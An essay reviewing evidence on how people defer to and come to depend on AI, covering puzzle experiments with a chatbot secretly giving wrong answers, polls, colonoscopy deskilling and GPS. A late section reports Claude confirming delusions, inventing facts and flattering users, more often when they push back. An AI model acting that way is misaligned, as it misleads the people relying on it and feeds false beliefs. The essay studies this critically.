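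Anthropic also let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR analyse samples of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Benzinga (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. Much of the difference between 6% and more than half probably comes from the definitions. The later samples included conversations from Claude Code, a programming tool, and a programmer who lets Claude rewrite a payment system is delegating a consequential task but not asking for advice about how to live.

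### Following a wrong answer

Counting users doesn't measure deference, because someone who accepts a correct answer might have reached it alone. An experimenter can test for deference by making the machine give wrong answers on purpose. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

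In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. A third of them worked alone. The others could open a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It had secret instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to the rest, each time with a short explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

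| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chat available, machine right | 71.0% |
| Chat available, machine wrong | 31.5% |

The 80% figure exaggerates the machine's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. A better measure is the drop in accuracy, which was 14.3 points when the machine was wrong, although people opened the chat on only 53% of those puzzles. If an unopened chat made no difference, opening it lowered accuracy by about 27 points. So of every 80 people who adopted a wrong answer, roughly 27 would have been right without the machine and 53 would have been wrong anyway.

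Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over a defined task and stays in charge of the reasoning. People with the chat did slightly better overall, although the word "surrender" suggests a loss. They solved about 51% of the puzzles with a machine that was wrong about half the time, while people working alone solved 46%. If people followed the machine's advice in the same way however accurate it was, it would have needed to be right only 36% of the time for them to match people working alone. The participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the chat.

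The effect on confidence is more worrying. Having the chat raised people's confidence in their answers by 12 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the gain in accuracy. Those who had faced more wrong answers weren't reliably less confident. People no longer had an accurate sense of how often they were wrong, which is a problem even if it makes sense to defer to a source that is usually right.

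Time pressure didn't clearly make people more likely to follow wrong advice, but it made their results depend heavily on the machine's accuracy. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people who opened the chat at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when the machine was right and 12% when it was wrong.

A third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table covers only puzzles where people opened the chat.

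| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 87.6% | 20.0% |
| Pay and feedback | 92.2% | 42.3% |

Pay and feedback together made people better at telling good advice from bad, though the experiment can't show which of the two had the larger effect. Even so, people accepted 58% of the wrong answers. They mostly didn't check, although, unlike people who consult an oracle, they could have done so with simple arithmetic.

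The results also bear on DeGraff's suggestion that people defer to machines because they don't understand them. The chat explained every answer and people still followed it, but information about its mistakes made them more careful. This favours the simpler view that people go by how reliable a machine seems. Shaw and Nave didn't properly test this, though, because they didn't compare answers with and without explanations.

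Puzzles also differ greatly from decisions about health or money. Anthropic cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that people are very likely to follow AI guidance whether the stakes are low or high.

### Aversion and appreciation

Ten years earlier, psychologists worried that people were too reluctant to follow machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people forecast, for example, business students' performance from their applications. Participants then chose whether to stake their bonus on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

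Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They shifted their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

The two findings are compatible because the participants knew different things. Logg's participants didn't learn whether the advice was any good, so they had to rely on algorithms' general reputation. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model fail, and they forgave a person's mistakes more readily. In later experiments, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Experts in national security in Logg's study gave the algorithm's advice less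 weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

Chatbots are likely to encourage appreciation of machine advice rather than aversion to it, because users seldom find out that an answer was wrong and can edit or argue with the answers they get. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who saw the mistakes followed more of the right answers, so seeing errors improved their judgement of the advice and did not put them off it in general. That comparison leaves out anyone who was so put off that they stopped opening the chat.

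### Distrusting AI and using it anyway

In opinion polls, Americans view AI more negatively than positively. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by Semafor, nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly. Gallup notes that attitudes had improved for two years before this, and that young adults' views have worsened the most. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 17% expect AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next decade and 42% expect a negative one. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority call AI's present impact mixed, and far more of the rest call it negative than positive.

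Landymore's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* reports that Americans were using chatbots more than ever, even though only 16% of respondents in a Pew Research poll expected AI to have a positive impact.

The polls and the usage figures concern different judgements, so they don't conflict. Pollsters ask how AI will affect the country and jobs, and what large companies will do with it. Someone can expect all of that to go badly and still think a chatbot is probably right about whether two medicines are safe together. Whether to rely on the chatbot for that question depends on how it compares with the alternative, which may be a guess late on a Sunday night.

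Distrust of chatbots' answers does affect whether people defer to them. In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people how much they trusted AI. For each standard deviation of extra trust, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high. If people came to doubt what chatbots tell them, they would probably defer to them less. The polls mostly measure something other than trust in the answers, so a decline in AI's reputation is weak evidence that people are deferring less.

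People who don't use AI presumably account for some of the distrust of it, but not all. Young adults are among the heaviest users of chatbots, and nearly half of them told Bentley and Gallup that AI does more harm than good.

### Skill after the machine is gone

Dependence takes longer to study than deference. Researchers have to measure people's skill, let them use a machine for a while, and then measure it again without the machine. Colonoscopy suits this kind of study because hospitals already record how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and doctors can easily switch off the software that highlights suspicious spots on the screen.

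The best-known result comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma (Poland) or at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (Norway).

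| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer examinations, although each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the published account doesn't make clear how the researchers selected patients, or how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The later patients did include more men, who have more adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate.

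Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was running. Their apparent improvement afterwards disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did very few examinations in the last stage, which raised the group's average.

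The Norwegian trial is better designed, since it followed the same doctors through every stage, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The statistical uncertainty is also wide enough that their detection rate could have fallen to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. And the Norwegians stopped using the software completely, while the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others. Doctors who expect help on some days may look less carefully on the rest without having lost any ability. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used such software, which suggests how this habit might form.

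There is little other evidence on lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies only one study with direct evidence, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors. Zhou also cites an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without it. That shows they made less effort at the time, which is much of the point of using a tool, but not that they had become worse writers.

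If the Polish result is real, trials may also overstate the software's benefit. In a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may have made some of the unassisted examinations worse. If so, part of the difference in such trials comes from AI making up for a loss it caused.

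### People who say they can't decide alone

Tests of skill would miss someone who can make a decision but no longer feels able to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such people in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They filtered out purely technical conversations, had a Claude model rate the rest, and checked a sample of its ratings against human judgements. Anthropic's summary gives the rates for the most severe cases.

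| Pattern | What counts as severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't function without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
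| Authority projection | The user treats Claude as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

Sharma and colleagues rated the three kinds of distortion as risks, judging whether a conversation could mislead someone, because they usually couldn't see what happened next. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in about 1 conversation in 2,100, and had taken an action that didn't reflect their values in about 1 in 5,600. Some of those users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it immediately. Mild versions of the three distortions were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

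Low rates can still involve many people. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a round number that Sharma and colleagues use, a rate of 1 in 2,500 means 40,000 conversations a day with someone who can't cope without it. The number of people is probably smaller, since dependent users return often. The ratings also include some false cases, such as users who had Claude call *them* "Master". But they mostly detect dependence that people put into words, so they would miss an accountant who has stopped checking Claude's sums and never says she relies on it.

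About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development. People handed over judgements on matters where nobody keeps a record of accuracy, such as whether a boyfriend is manipulative. This sort of deference evidently doesn't require a good record, although in the argument for machine authority people defer because the machine has proved more accurate than they are.

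In some cases where people seem to defer to Claude, Claude is closer to deferring to them. Claude most often distorted a user's view of reality by agreeing with it. If a man already believes that his colleagues are spying on him and Claude agrees, he keeps his own opinion and gains support for it. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't. Ancient oracles sometimes gave way too. In 480 BC the Athenians disliked Delphi's first answer about the Persian invasion, so they asked again and received a more hopeful one.

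Anthropic has since trained Claude to resist this pressure, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the previous model in a stress test on relationship advice. This should improve the advice. It also means users will more often hear views they don't already hold and have to decide whether to defer to them.

Companies have a commercial reason to be slow to reduce these risks. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion than to others. Their ratings fell below average when they had acted on the advice and regretted it, but those who had come to believe something false stayed satisfied. A company that trained its models only to please users would therefore tend to make the problem worse. Between late 2024 and late 2025, risky conversations became more common among those that users rated. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and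 the people who leave ratings may have changed.

### From dependence to authority

People now commonly consult machines, and the experiments show that people defer to machine answers even when those answers are wrong. The evidence that people come to depend on machines is much weaker, and comes from a small minority of users and one disputed study of doctors. There is even less evidence for the final step, in which the machine's answer becomes the standard for judging every other answer.

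Colonoscopy offers some evidence against that step. Dennett warned that doctors who defied a superior machine would risk a malpractice suit. But in its 2025 guideline on detection software, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against using it, because nobody knew whether it prevented cancer deaths. Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried one system for three months, saw no significant difference in detection, and stopped using it. These doctors judged the software by its results and were free to give it up, though a more accurate machine might be harder to refuse.

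People have relied on experts for much longer, and Sharma and colleagues stress that treating a doctor as an authority is common and appropriate. Doctors control access to medicines and much of what patients know about their own health. In return, the profession trains them in ethics and requires them to respect patients' choices. A patient can also get a second opinion from a doctor who makes different mistakes, whereas someone who asks the same chatbot again, or asks a friend who uses it, is likely to get the same mistakes.

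Calculators are the most reassuring precedent. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills. That result depended on the lessons and on calculators doing only one kind of task, whereas people now ask chatbots about more than any school subject covers.

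Satellite navigation is a closer match, because people use it all day and aren't taught to manage without it. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that drivers who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most in the meantime. The sample is tiny, but the timing suggests that the GPS use preceded the decline.

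Whether such a loss matters depends on whether people will need the skill again. Sharma and colleagues don't consider sailors disempowered if they have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. That is reasonable as long as the satellites work. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015 because an enemy might disable GPS. Hospitals could take a similar precaution by having doctors work without AI at regular intervals. Recording what the doctors find would also show whether the Polish result was real.
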